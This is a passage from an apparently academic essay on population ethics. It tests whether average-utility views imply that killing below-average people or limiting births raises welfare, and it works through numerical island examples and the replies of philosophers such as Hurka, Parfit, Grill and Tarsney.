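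The first bracket is the composition effect and the second is the resource effect. Suppose the islanders at 4 and 2 die and their food raises each of the other three by 1, to 11, 9 and 7. The average rises from 6 to 9. The composition effect accounts for two of those three points and the resource effect for one. The survivors gain 3 units in total, and the dead lose 6.

An equal society is safe from such killing only if it has enough resources. On the earlier island where people work, 200 equally happy people have a welfare of 1.39 each. Killing some of them would have no composition effect, since nobody is below average, but 100 people would have 1.61 each. A planner maximising the momentary average would therefore kill half of them, and could choose by lot because the score would be the same whichever half died. (In the manna case, the planner would leave only one islander alive.) Each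 year the survivors would gain about 22 units of welfare in total, while the dead would lose about 139.

A critic of averaging therefore cannot answer the case for killing just by correcting for the composition effect. The resource effect really does benefit people, and a fall in births can produce it too. But the momentary average omits the harm of producing it by killing, because it doesn't count the years the victims lose once they are dead.

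### The critics and their wording

The objection was already familiar in 1982. Hurka listed seven writers who had made it: James Meade, Richard Henson, Robert Nozick, Philip Devine, Peter Singer, Robert Scott and Wayne Sumner. He was not sure that they all had A2 in mind, and thought that critics had often overlooked how many average theories there were.

In the best-known version, Nozick (1974) wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that maximising average utility allows someone to "kill everyone else if that would make him ecstatic". He added that it is no good replying that the average will drop after the killer's own death. Whether that reply works depends on the theory. It works on A2, because the killer gains a few decades of ecstasy but all the later years in which other people would have been alive are lost. Nozick's case does count against A4, and against anyone who looks only at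 the average straight after the killing.

Later critics have been more careful about which average they mean. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, observed that some writers apply the average principle only to the lives lived at any one time. He wrote that it would then have been better if "all but the best-off people had just dropped dead". Nobody kills anyone in this case, so a ban on killing does not answer the objection. Parfit framed his own versions of the principle so that they don't have this implication.

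Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) write in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that the average principle, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing people whose welfare is below average, provided that no one else is affected. They therefore judge only complete histories, using welfare over whole lives, so that the victims still count.

### Counting only the future

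On A2, leaving the past out of the calculation makes no difference to any decision. Some people may want to leave it out, since nothing we do now can change it, but doing so takes the same amount off the score of every option. Killing people who will be below average therefore still raises the score.

Leaving out the past can greatly change an average taken per person. Hurka noted that some future-only theories also require the killing of below-average people, but differ slightly on who counts as below average. Suppose an old woman has five years left at a welfare of 12 a year, and three young people each have fifty years left at 8 a year. Her remaining welfare is 60 and theirs is 400 each, so the average is 315. If she dies today, the average over the three people who still have a future is 400.

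She is the happiest person on the island, so her death would lower the momentary average from 9 to 8. On the future-only average, however, she would be the first to be killed, because she is old. Counting only the future puts anyone with little time left at risk, such as a cheerful patient with a terminal illness.

Her death raises the future-only average only because she drops out of the count. If we keep counting everyone who was alive when the planner decided, her remaining welfare is zero and the average is 1,200 divided by four, or 300, which is lower than if she had lived. So an averager can ignore the past without favouring her death, but only by continuing to count the people who die.

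### Grief, fear and lost work

An averager can reply that a killing will almost never raise average welfare once we include its side effects, such as grief, fear and the loss of a worker.

If the side effects of a killing make the survivors lose a total of L units of welfare a year, the new average is (nm − w − L)/(n − 1), which is higher than m only when L is less than m − w. In Hurka's world of 1,000 people, m − w is 99.9, so a killing would lower the average if the survivors lost more than 99.9 units a year between them, or about a tenth of a unit each. The limit on the total loss is almost the same in a world of eight billion, where even very slight unease in everyone would exceed it.

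This makes the reply stronger than critics tend to allow. A public programme of culling would very probably fail the test, because everybody would know that they could be killed next if they had a run of bad luck, or once enough less happy people had died.

Grief protects people less than fear does, because it fades while the gain to the average lasts for as long as the victim would have lived. The man at 900 had forty years left, so his death raises the sum of the yearly averages unless the survivors lose at least about 4,000 units in total. Two close friends who each lost 200 units a year for five years would lose only 2,000.

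The reply is weakest when nobody finds out. Nozick asks whether utilitarians would think it all right to kill people painlessly in the night if nobody announced it first. Nobody would be afraid beforehand, and if the death looked natural, nobody would be afraid afterwards. An averager can answer that secrets come out. Suppose every islander would lose 50 units a year for twenty years if the killing were discovered, about a million units in total. For a gain equivalent to 4,000 units, the planner should then kill only if the chance of discovery is below 0.4%. That might rule out killing in nearly every real case. But hardly anyone believes that the wrongness of murder depends on the murderer's chance of getting caught, as this answer implies.

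Nozick also asks how a utilitarian could explain what potential victims are worried about, and whether a policy should rest on a fear that the utilitarian must regard as irrational. This seems less convincing, because an averager can accept that death is bad for the person who dies, since it takes away good years, and that people are therefore right to fear it. But the momentary average counts the fear and not the lost years that make it reasonable.

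The side effects of killing also protect some people much better than others. A farmer with a large family and good land is fairly safe, because many people would grieve for her and lose the grain she grows. A sick man who can't work and has no relatives is hardly protected at all, and his welfare is also more likely to be below average.

The momentary average can also count against rescuing people, and letting them die requires no secrecy and breaks no rule against killing. The economist David Friedman supposes that the same money could save ten lives in Africa or one in Europe, and that Europeans are happier than the world average and Africans less happy. Saving the ten would then lower the momentary average and saving the European would raise it, though total utility favours the ten unless European lives are at least ten times happier. On the lifetime average, each of the eleven rescues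 would be an improvement, as long as the years it added were good.

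## Averaging over whole lives: how much of the case for killing remains

When a below-average islander dies, the momentary average rises because she is no longer counted, but a lifetime average includes everyone who ever lives. If she dies at forty, she still counts as one person, with less welfare than she would have had by eighty. If n people ever live and she loses d units of welfare by dying, the lifetime average falls by d/n, however happy she was compared with everyone else. This assumes that nobody else's welfare changes and no births depend on her.

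In Hurka's world of 1,000 people, the death of the man at 900 raised the momentary average by 0.1 a year. But if those 1,000 people are the only ones who ever live, his death lowers the lifetime average by 36, because he loses 36,000 units and, as Hurka points out, still counts among the people who have lived.

The lifetime average measures how well people's lives go, so it makes sense to include the dead even though they have no welfare now. *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that if a death affects nobody else, it lowers this average exactly when it is bad for the person who dies.

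### Grill's reply to Early Death

Grill uses the name Early Death for the objection that averaging implies it is good when below-average people die. He thinks we can easily answer it by averaging lifetime welfare. He discusses it mainly because philosophers still raise it and because it gives them one more reason to prefer lifetime to momentary welfare.

However, the answer depends on how many times we count each life. Grill wants to score each year separately and add up the scores, so he has to decide which year or years to count a life in. The obvious choice is every year it lasts. Grill tests this on a population of two. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48, because the last ten years would have been good but not very good.

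| | Second person dies at 80 | Second person dies at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime welfare of the two people | 90 and 50 | 90 and 48 |
| Average in each of the first 70 years | 70 | 69 |
| Average in each of the last 10 years | 70 | 90 |
| Sum of the yearly averages | 5,600 | 5,730 |
| Ordinary lifetime average | 70 | 69 |

The early death scores 130 units higher, although it is worse for the person who dies and no better for the other. It lowers the average by 1 in each of the first 70 years but raises it by 20 in each of the last ten, when only the happier person is alive. The ordinary lifetime average, which counts each person once, falls from 70 to 69.

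Counting a life every year also gives long lives extra weight. A life of 88 years counts eleven times as often as a life of 8 years, even though the extra years already raise its lifetime welfare. A government could easily make this mistake by publishing the average expected lifetime welfare of its current residents every year and trying to maximise the sum of those figures. Some early deaths would still raise that sum, even though it is based on lifetime welfare.

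Grill looks for a safer way to attach lives to years and finds only one. Spreading each person's welfare evenly over the years of their life doesn't work, because a treatment that gave a man ten more years at 1.8 units a year would lower the score if everyone else had 2. Counting each life in the year of death fails too. In his example, a person who dies a year early loses 10 units, but is counted in a year when the only other person to die had a very poor life. That year's average rises from 10 to 45 and the next year's stays at 90, so the score goes up by 35.

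He therefore counts each life in the year it begins, which a later death cannot change. This protects people from Early Death, but Tarsney and colleagues show that moving a birth to a different year can raise the score under his method even when everyone is worse off. The ordinary lifetime average does not depend on dates, so it avoids both problems.

### People whose remaining years would be bad

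Grill allows one obvious exception to his reply. If every further year would make someone's life worse, an earlier death raises both her lifetime welfare and the average across lives. Suppose a woman's life has gone well so far, totalling 300 units of welfare, but she faces ten years of illness at −2 units a year. Her lifetime welfare will be 280 if she lives through them and 300 if she dies now. Grill finds it intuitive that the earlier death would be better, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should bring it about.

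When welfare is averaged over whole lives, killing the woman raises the average only if her remaining years would be bad for her, whether she is above or below average. Far fewer people meet this condition than fall below the momentary average. The total view gives the same answer, as does anyone who thinks that death can sometimes be a mercy.

The planner would still have to know that the years would be bad, and a modest chance of recovery would change the answer. If the woman has more than a one-in-three chance of instead having ten years at 4 units a year, living on is better for her on average.

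It also matters which level of welfare counts as zero. *Weighing Lives* (Cullity, 2005), a review of the philosopher John Broome's book of the same name, explains that Broome distinguishes two levels that people often confuse: the level at which it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living, and the level at which it is neither better nor worse to add a new person to the population. Broome thinks the second may be a good deal higher. A planner who used that higher level to decide who would be better off dead would kill people whose lives were well worth continuing.

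### Deaths that change who is born

A death can also affect the lifetime average by preventing births. A new life with below-average welfare lowers this average even if the life is good, so the planner could have a reason to kill someone who is going to have children. Suppose only 1,000 people will ever live on the island, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, unless one of them, a thirty-year-old woman, has three children with a lifetime welfare of 60 each. Killing her now would reduce her lifetime welfare from 100 to 40.

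| What happens | People who ever live | Total welfare | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lives and has three children | 1,003 | 100,180 | 99.88 |
| The planner kills her | 1,000 | 99,940 | 99.94 |
| She lives and has no children | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100.00 |

Killing her results in higher average welfare than letting her have the children. In a large population this happens roughly whenever the children's combined shortfall from the average (here 3 × 40 = 120) is greater than what the woman loses (60). On the total view, killing her is much worse, because she would lose 60 units of welfare and the 180 units her children would have had would never exist.

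The lifetime average is highest, though, when she lives and has no children. Killing is never the best option as long as the planner can prevent the same births in some other way. Contraception prevents them without taking anything from the woman's remaining years except whatever she would have gained from being a parent. This is the main reason the lifetime average leads to birth limits where the momentary average leads to culls. But if people ignored the limit and the planner had no other way to enforce it, killing would still give a higher lifetime average than doing nothing.

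Deaths can also make room for births, and in such cases the lifetime average protects people better than the total does. For example, two islands might each have exactly two people alive at any time, each with a welfare of 1 a year. On one island people live for 80 years, while on the other each person dies at 40 and is replaced by a newborn. Over 80 years both islands have a total of 160 units, but the long-lived island has two lives worth 80 each and the short-lived island has four worth 40 each. Arrhenius, in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, reports a widespread opinion that it is better to lengthen existing happy lives than to create new ones, even when total welfare is the same. The lifetime average also ranks the long-lived island higher, while the total view ranks the two equally. If the short-lived islanders had 1.1 a year, their island would rank higher on the total view, with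 176 units against 160, but lower on the lifetime average, with 44 against 80.

### Deaths that free resources

The remaining case for killing comes from scarcity. Suppose 164 people live on the earlier island where people also work, so each consumes 4.44 units and has a welfare of 1.49 a year. Average welfare is highest at 100 people, so a planner maximising the momentary average would kill 64 people.

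Each of the 100 survivors would then have 1.61 units of welfare a year, about 0.12 more than before, while each victim would lose 1.49 for every year they would have lived. In total, the survivors would gain about 12 units a year and the victims would lose about 95. If everyone had forty years left, the lifetime average of these 164 people would fall by about 20 units, so a planner who averaged over whole lives would not kill any of them.

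The result is different with 800 people. Each consumes only 1.23 units and has a welfare of 0.21 a year, so total welfare is about 166 a year. If the planner kills 410 of them, the other 390 each have a welfare of 0.88 a year, and the total rises to about 342. The survivors together gain about 261 units a year, and the victims lose about 85. If everyone would otherwise have lived another forty years, the killing raises the average lifetime welfare of the 800 by almost 9 units. So averaging over whole lives does not rule out culling in general, and on this crowded island it favours killing more than half the population.

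The total view implies the same cull, because the total and lifetime-average views have the same implications for every death once the set of people who ever live is fixed. Let P be the welfare that the n people who ever live have already had, and R the welfare they have still to come. The lifetime average is (P + R)/n. Killing cannot change P, and if it does not affect who is born, it cannot change n either. The planner can therefore raise the lifetime average only by raising R, which is also the only way to raise the total.

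We can find where killing starts to raise the score by applying the Meade rule in reverse. A death removes the victim's welfare, w(c), and lets the others share what the victim consumed beyond what he or she produced.

| People on the island | What one victim loses a year | What the others gain a year in total |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1.49 | 0.46 |
| 390 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 800 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The others gain more from a death than the victim loses only when the island has more than 390 people, the total-view optimum. Leaving side effects aside, both views therefore favour deaths only above that number. Above 990 people, everyone's welfare is negative, so on both views a death would be an improvement even if it freed no resources. A planner who maximised the momentary average would keep reducing the population from 390 to 100 people, whose total welfare of 161 is less than the 166 that the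 original 800 had.

This threshold applies if everyone works equally well and shares equally. Suppose instead that one islander cannot work. Her death frees everything she consumes, and with a logarithmic welfare curve the others together gain about 1 unit a year by sharing it, whatever the size of her share. On both views, her death is then an improvement if her own welfare is below 1, which happens once the island has more than about 338 people, before it reaches the optimum.

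Her position is much worse if she needs more than other people do. Suppose that, with only 164 people on the island, she has to consume 10 units a year to be as well off as everyone else. Those 10 units would give the others about 2.25 units of welfare a year, and she would lose only 1.49 by dying. The planner could get the same result without killing her by refusing to provide her care. This seems to me a more serious difficulty than the cull of the 800, because it can arise without overcrowding if someone has an illness that takes a lot of resources to treat. It comes from adding up welfare across people, so the total view faces it equally.

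The calculations also treat death as zero further welfare, so the victim loses only the years they would have had. Broome's *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* defends a quantitative answer of this kind, rejecting both the view that death takes nothing from a person and the view that it takes everything. If death did take everything, in a sense that no gain to others could outweigh, the lifetime average would never favour killing anyone with good years ahead. A limited extra harm would have to be large to remove the case for killing. With 800 people and forty years left for each, death would have to harm the victim by about 30 units beyond the lost years, which are themselves worth only about 8, before the planner would have no reason to begin killing.

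Fear and grief are a more realistic obstacle. After the cull from 800 to 390, total welfare rises by about 176 units a year, or 0.45 per survivor. If fear and grief reduced each survivor's welfare by more than 0.45 a year, the killings would lower the lifetime average. Each survivor has a welfare of only 0.88 a year, and has just seen more than half the people they knew killed.

A birth limit would also bring the population down to 390, but the 800 would have to live on 1.23 units each until their numbers fell. The remaining argument for a cull is that it avoids this wait. But the reduction might not last. Broome notes in *The value of living longer* that people tend to have fewer children as death rates fall. If they also have more children when death rates rise, new births would use up some of the resources the cull had freed.

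### Whether anyone has a welfare at a moment

All these calculations assign each person an amount of welfare in each year. In *Précis of The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, the philosopher Ben Bramble (2021) argues that only a whole life can go well or badly for somebody, and that we are speaking metaphorically when we say a friend is thriving at the moment. If he is right, these yearly amounts don't exist, so there is nothing for the momentary average to be an average of.

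He has two arguments against the idea of welfare at a time. The first is that people have self-interested reasons to do only what will make their lives as a whole go better, so we don't need the concept. The second is that nobody has a credible theory of what welfare at a time would be. A pleasure takes time, so it can't fit into an instant. Knowledge and achievement depend on what happened before, and sometimes on what happens later, so they don't belong to a single moment either.

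In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble argues that if moments mattered in themselves, as whole lives do, we would have to add the value of every second to the value of the whole life, which he considers absurd. Bradley (2021) replies in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* that this would count the same goods twice. On his view, a good day and a good life both consist of basic goods, such as episodes of pleasure, and we should count each of these once. He also asks why pleasures would make a life better if they had no value of their own.

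Bradley's reply seems convincing, and he also argues that he and Bramble disagree less than Bramble thinks. Bramble accepts that lives contain events that make them better or worse, and that these events happen at particular times. We can use those events to define how well someone is doing this year, even if the whole life comes first in the explanation. Višak, in *How to Resist Bramble's Arguments against Temporal Well-Being*, also doubts Bramble's suggestion that mainly philosophers believe in welfare at a time, since non-philosophers talk about it constantly.

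Even if momentary welfare exists, it doesn't follow that we can judge a population moment by moment. Broome's objection is more useful here than Bramble's because it grants that momentary welfare exists. He compares two populations like the islands above, one with long lives and one with lives half as long. At every moment each has two people alive with the same welfare, so anyone who judges each moment separately has to call the populations equally good. Broome thinks this is surely wrong, because it is good for people to live longer, and the length of a life can't be seen by looking at any single moment. A utilitarian who only adds up welfare can accept the result, but most people will side with Broome.

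One might try to repair the momentary score by including the length of each person's life in their welfare at every moment. Broome tests this with another pair of populations, each with two people alive at any time. In the first, everybody lives for two years. In the second, one of the two people alive at any time lives for three years and the other for one. The two lengths always add up to four years, so the repaired score is the same for both populations. But three-quarters of the people in the second population live for only one year, and the average life there lasts a year and a half. The score doesn't reflect this because it counts people with long lives at more moments, as in Grill's example of the two people who live to 80 and 70.

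Someone who accepts momentary welfare can also deny that a good life is just a sum of good years. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman rejects simple addition and compares two lives with equal sums of momentary welfare. One rises from a deprived childhood to a happy old age, while the other falls from a blissful childhood to a miserable end. Many people think the rising life is better. Cullity makes a similar point about Nelson Mandela, who was badly off in prison but whose life as a whole was better for him, Cullity suggests, because he triumphed over that hardship. A planner who judged Mandela's prospects by his welfare in prison would have badly underestimated how much he would lose by dying then.

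The same idea can also put someone at greater risk. If a long decline spoils a life, a man might have a better life by dying before the decline begins, even though he would have enjoyed every remaining year. His early death would then raise the lifetime average, but it would also be better for him, which was never true of the man at 900 in Hurka's happy world. Most people who expect their seventies to be a little less happy than their sixties don't think they would be better off dying at seventy, so only a strong preference for rising lives would put many people at risk.

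A lifetime average needs only one number for each life, so it can still be used even if Bramble is right about moments or Velleman is right about addition. The lifetime average and the total would also still agree about a fixed set of people. But the optimum of 390 people on the island comes from adding up yearly welfare, so anyone who thinks the welfare of a life is not simply that sum would have to recalculate it.

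## When the average view counts a happy birth as a loss

A death changes the welfare of a life that the lifetime average already includes, but a birth adds a new life to it. If n people have a lifetime average of m, and a new person with a lifetime welfare of w affects nobody else, the average changes by

(w − m) / (n + 1)

The birth is therefore a loss whenever w is below m, even if the child would have a good life. On an island where the average is 100, a planner would prefer that a girl whose life is worth 60 had never been born. Once she exists, the planner has a reason to keep her alive, because an early death would lower the average further.

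Greaves points out that this conflicts with the mere addition principle, which holds that adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse. Many philosophers are willing to give up the principle. But she says it is puzzling how the extra people could make things worse when they are glad to be alive and hurt nobody.

### Ending a happy history

Hurka imagines that human lives up to now have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, on a scale where the best real lives today contain about 1,000. Then the climate changes, and without winter's ice and snow each new life will contain only 90,000 units. Every new birth would lower the average, so according to the lifetime average view, people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

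Extinction could leave the average higher even if it were very hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to farm or to nurse them. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, including 8 billion now alive, and another 100 billion would follow. If those people are born, the lifetime average ends up at 95,000 units. If they aren't, each of the 8 billion could lose up to 62,500 units before the average fell that low. Someone halfway through life has only 50,000 units left to lose. If that is typical, killing everyone today would give an average of 96,000, which is still higher than if humanity carried on.

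A planner would prefer the 8 billion to live out their lives without having children. The comparison matters only if they have children anyway, as people tend to do.

Hurka's case is fanciful, but scarcity could easily produce a milder version. In the earlier example of an island with a seam of coal, people alive now have lives worth 3 and later generations would have lives worth 2. The lifetime average is highest if nobody is born after the first generation, even though everyone born later would have a good life.

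The past also changes how much the number of future people matters. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when there are a great many lives we can't affect, the average view ranks outcomes nearly the same way as a simple sum. A new life with welfare w adds w − c to that sum, where c is the average welfare of the people we can't affect.

One example compares raising 10 billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 with creating extra people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, the first option gives an average of 2, which no number of new people at 1.5 can match. But if a trillion past people had an average welfare of 1, raising the 10 billion lifts the overall average to only about 1.0099, and creating about 20.4 billion new people does the same. So someone who wants to maximise average welfare and counts past people may have to care a great deal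 about population size. Human survival is then hugely valuable if future lives will be better than past ones, and hugely bad if they will be worse.

### Consulting the ancient Egyptians

A couple on the island are deciding whether to have a child, whose life would be worth 60. The island's records show 1,000 earlier lives with an average of 55, so the birth would raise the average. Then archaeologists dig up a forgotten settlement where 500 people had lives worth 80. The average for the island's whole history is now about 63, so the same birth would lower it, even though nothing about the child, the parents or the neighbours has changed.

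Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, as Tarsney and colleagues note, and Parfit (1984) gave it its usual form in *Reasons and Persons*. On the average view, having a child today is more likely to be bad if the ancient Egyptians lived very well, yet Parfit thought it obvious that research in Egyptology has no bearing on whether to have children. The distant future also matters on this view. If people will eventually live extremely well for many centuries, a child born before then is more likely to pull the average down. A planner who expected the island to grow rich would therefore allow only the births needed to reach that future.

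An averager can accept this and reply that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians is morally relevant, so a theory ought to be sensitive to it. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) mention this reply in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*. The reply is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone not already committed to the average view would believe it.

Parfit is more sympathetic to averaging when the choice is between two separate populations. Suppose only Eve and Adam ever live, and their lives are wonderful. On the average view, it would have been worse if a billion billion other people had lived instead, almost as well. Parfit finds this hard to believe but not absurd, since nobody would then have had a life quite as good as Eve's and Adam's. But the average view also implies that it would have been worse if those people had lived in addition to Eve and Adam, who would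 have lost nothing, and Parfit calls this absurd. A preference for quality over numbers can explain the first judgement without supporting the second.

Leaving past people out of the average doesn't help much. If we average only over people who live after we act, killing people can again raise the average. If we average over everyone alive now and everyone still to come, we get what Parfit calls How Only France Survives. A disease makes nearly everyone in the world sterile, and French scientists produce just enough of an antidote for France. Without the disease, the French would have had lives worth, say, 100, and ten times as many people elsewhere would have had lives worth 80, for an average of about 82. With the disease, only the French have descendants. The French miss out on the art and inventions of other nations, so their lives are worth 95. The average goes up by 13 points, although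 the French are worse off and so are most of the people who became sterile.

### Adding lives of suffering

The average doesn't depend on the neutral level, so adding a few terrible lives can lower it less than adding many fairly good ones. In an example from Tarsney and colleagues, ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −1 reduces the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 reduces it to 8.5. The average view therefore favours adding the person whose life is worse than nothing. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, the claim that adding lives of suffering can be better than adding lives worth living.

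The average view has an unpleasant implication for birth limits. Suppose 1,000 islanders have lives worth 100 each, and without a limit they would have 200 more children with lives worth 60 each. There is enough land that these children would take nothing from anyone. The planner could instead enforce a limit so harshly that every existing islander loses 5 units. Ten children are born anyway, and because the state refuses them schooling and medical care, their lives are worth −20 each.

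| Policy | Existing islanders | Children born | Total welfare | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 at 100 | 200 at 60 | 112,000 | 93.3 |
| Harsh enforcement | 1,000 at 95 | 10 at −20 | 94,800 | 93.9 |
| A limit everyone accepts | 1,000 at 100 | None | 100,000 | 100.0 |

The planner's first choice would be a limit that people accept without punishment. If that isn't possible, harsh enforcement gives higher average welfare than allowing the births of 200 modestly happy children, even though it makes every islander worse off and gives ten people miserable lives. If food were scarce, the 200 children would also reduce their neighbours' welfare, so the planner could justify even harsher penalties.

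When most people's lives are bad, the average view can favour more births. In Parfit's Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone suffer so much that the victims would kill themselves if they could. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less. If 1,000 victims have lives at −100 and have 1,000 children at −90, the average rises to −95, so on the average view they ought to have the children. This is even harder to accept than the sadistic conclusion, which is about which of two groups to add, because here the alternative is to add nobody.

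A planner could face a weaker version of this problem without any tyrants. On an island with a long history of famine, children born into a slightly milder famine would raise the lifetime average, even if their lives were still worse than nothing. The planner would then have a reason to oppose a birth limit when the island could least support more people.

One reply, which Gustafsson and Spears explain how an averager could make, is to deny that any life has negative welfare. People who never exist arguably have no welfare, which undermines the natural definition of the neutral level as the welfare of someone who never exists. The average view doesn't need a neutral level, so its defenders can refuse to say that any life falls below one. Neither the sadistic conclusion nor Hell Three can then be stated in terms of lives below a neutral level.

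This reply weakens the average view more than it helps. The people in Hell Three want their lives to end, and we can say what is wrong with creating more people like them without comparing them to people who never exist. An averager who gives up the neutral level also loses the best-known objection to the total view, the repugnant conclusion. That objection is about lives barely worth living, and no life can be barely worth living if there is no neutral level.

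### Grill's sum of averages

Grill tries to keep what is attractive in averaging while removing the influence of the distant past. Since he counts each life in the year it begins, he takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each year, aₜ, and adds up these averages over all T years:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

Summing yearly averages answers the original Egyptology objection, because ancient lives affect only the averages for ancient years. The archaeologists' discovery changes the island's score but not the difference a birth today would make. Summing also reverses the verdict in Hurka's case, implying that humanity should continue, because each future year with births adds 90,000 to the sum and each year without them adds nothing.

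Counting a year without births as zero creates a small problem. If one mother gave birth a few minutes after midnight on New Year's Eve instead of before, the new year's score could go from zero to very high. Grill therefore suggests scoring each year by the average for everyone born within 15 years of it on either side. A year then scores zero only in a gap of at least 31 years without births.

Grill's formula still doesn't depend on how many people are born. One child a year with a life worth 100 scores higher than a million a year with lives worth 99, so a planner with limited land would allow as few births as possible. In the extreme case, the population is a single happy person who clones herself on her deathbed, and her clone later does the same.

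Grill thinks people attracted to averaging may be able to accept this. When a tiny population seems to lack something, we may be missing culture and diversity, not extra welfare. He suggests imagining that exact copies of existing people are added to the world. If the copies seem less valuable than ordinary new people, we value something besides welfare. Anyone still unconvinced could give some extra value to, say, the first million good lives that begin in each period. That seems sensible, but it means accepting that the number of people matters up to a point.

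The sadistic conclusion also remains, because the ten people at a welfare of 10 could all have been born in the same year. Grill considers this a serious problem, and it is one reason he averages only over future lives worth living.

Adding up the years creates another difficulty, which Hurka had already raised against sums of averages. A long enough history of barely good lives will score higher than a shorter history of excellent ones. Grill gives an example using a scale on which 1 is barely above neutral and 1,000 may be the best possible life. Five billion years at 1, roughly the time the sun has left, would score the same as five million years at 1,000.

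He is inclined to accept this, partly because nobody has reliable intuitions about such long periods. It may also be easier to accept than the usual repugnant conclusion for people who care more about how long humanity lasts than how many people there are. For those who disagree, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages. If we squared each year's average, for instance, the five million excellent years would score a thousand times as much as the five billion poor ones. But under any such fixed weighting, a long enough poor history would still match the excellent one's score.

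Tarsney and colleagues reply that Grill has only moved the Egyptology problem from the past to the present. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child could not have known that Egypt existed. On Grill's view, though, whether her child made the world better or worse would depend partly on the Egyptians born in the same year, and on aliens too far away to contact. If animals count, parents might have a reason to avoid a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch, because their happy child would make less difference to the average. And according to physics, there is no single answer to who in distant galaxies was born in the same year, because observers moving at different speeds will disagree.

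Their most damaging objection is the earlier one about moving a birth to a different year. Suppose two people with lives worth 100 and 60 are born in the first year, and one with a life worth 40 in the second. The yearly averages are 80 and 40, which add up to 120. Now suppose the person whose life is worth 60 is born in the second year instead, and everyone loses 1 unit. The averages become 99 and 49, and their sum rises to 148, although everyone is worse off. Neither the total nor the ordinary lifetime average could rise under that change. Grill's version handles extinction better than the lifetime average does, but this flaw seems to outweigh that advantage.

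### Defences of the average view

Almost every philosopher who discusses these cases treats them as a refutation of the average view, but Pressman (2015) defends it in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*. He observes that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications, and argues that we should endorse average utilitarianism. If he is right about the other theories, as Arrhenius's impossibility theorems suggest, then Hell Three alone is not enough to reject the average view. We also need some way to decide whether Hell Three, which an averager has to accept, is worse than the repugnant conclusion, which a totaller has to accept.

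John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives a positive reason to choose the average. He considers a family deciding whether to have another child. If the child is born, he thinks everyone in the family should count equally, including the child. If not, he thinks only the existing members should count, because it makes no sense to give weight to a child who doesn't exist. Suppose four people would each have a welfare of 10 without the child, and all five would have 9 with it. The child's birth would raise the total from 40 to 45, but everyone in the smaller family would be better off than anyone in the larger one. John Q concludes that the family should stay as it is, and that a society should likewise maximise average welfare.

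Many people will agree about this family, but the case supports only a weaker claim than the average view. Suppose instead that the fifth member would have a welfare of 8 and the other four would stay at 10. The average still falls, to 9.6, though nobody is worse off than before. John Q's reasoning gives no obvious reason to object to this child. Parfit thought most of us would accept that it is bad if everyone who lives is worse off than everyone who would have lived otherwise. He had already suspected that some averagers started from this belief and rashly changed "all" to "on average".

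John Q also answers the objection that the average view prefers one blissful person to billions of very happy ones. He says that human beings are social animals and castaways do not live well, so a blissful population of one could not exist. He adds that families and governments start from the people they have and never choose between populations in the abstract. Those people may decide to have fewer children so that they and their children can live better. World population could fall for many generations before it became too small to sustain a modern civilisation, and at that point it might make sense to encourage births. He cites the writer Charlie Stross's estimate of 100 million as a lower bound.

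This is a fair answer about policy, and it fits the earlier island example, where average welfare peaked at 100 people rather than one. It doesn't help with the sadistic conclusion or the happy fifth child, because both start from an existing population.

When John Q returned to the subject in 2026, Chris Bertram also accused him of rescuing utilitarianism with ad hoc restrictions on who counts. Bertram thought Sidgwick and Parfit had been right to follow the arguments to their conclusions, and that those conclusions were a reason to reject utilitarianism. John Q replied that finding an ethical theory with sound axioms and no restrictions was a nineteenth-century ambition, and that similar projects had ended in impossibility results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. He may be right that any workable theory needs some restriction. But it doesn't follow that we should leave out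 the people who would exist only if we made a different choice, and a totaller could use the same excuse to set aside the repugnant conclusion.

Gustafsson and Spears raise an objection that none of these replies can answer, and it doesn't rely on negative welfare, ancient history or enormous numbers. In their example, an island's planner must choose between two policies before knowing whether it will rain, and the chance of rain is one in two. Bob is already alive, but Ann will be born only if it rains, and her life will be worth 1 under either policy.

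| | Rain: Ann | Rain: Bob | Rain: average | Drought: Bob | Drought: average | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Policy B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob is the only person whose welfare depends on the choice, and policy B is better for him. Each policy gives him an even chance of 1, but otherwise he gets 9 under B and only 7 under A. A planner who maximises the expected average will still choose A, because Bob's good outcome under B comes when Ann exists and so counts only half as much towards the average.

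An averager could try to avoid this problem by calculating each person's expected welfare, assuming that they exist, and then averaging across people. Gustafsson and Spears show that this method can favour an option with a lower average whether or not it rains. In their example, one option gives averages of 5 and 1 in the two cases and another gives 6 and 2, yet the method selects the first. The total view avoids the problem with Ann and Bob because Ann's presence doesn't dilute Bob's gain, and it favours policy B by 5.5 to 4.5.

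## Repeated limits on a population that keeps growing

If births keep outnumbering deaths after the island's population is reduced to its best size, it will grow past that size again. A planner who wants the highest average welfare therefore has to keep intervening, either with a permanent rule or with periodic corrections.

Suppose the island has 100 people, the number at which average welfare peaks in the earlier model, and its population grows by 2% a year. China's population grew this fast between 1949 and 1978, according to *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China* (Liu, Wu and Lin, 1980). The island gains only 2 people in the first year, but the people added eventually have children too, and after 25 years the island has 64 more people.

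| Years of growth | People | Consumption of each | Welfare of each |
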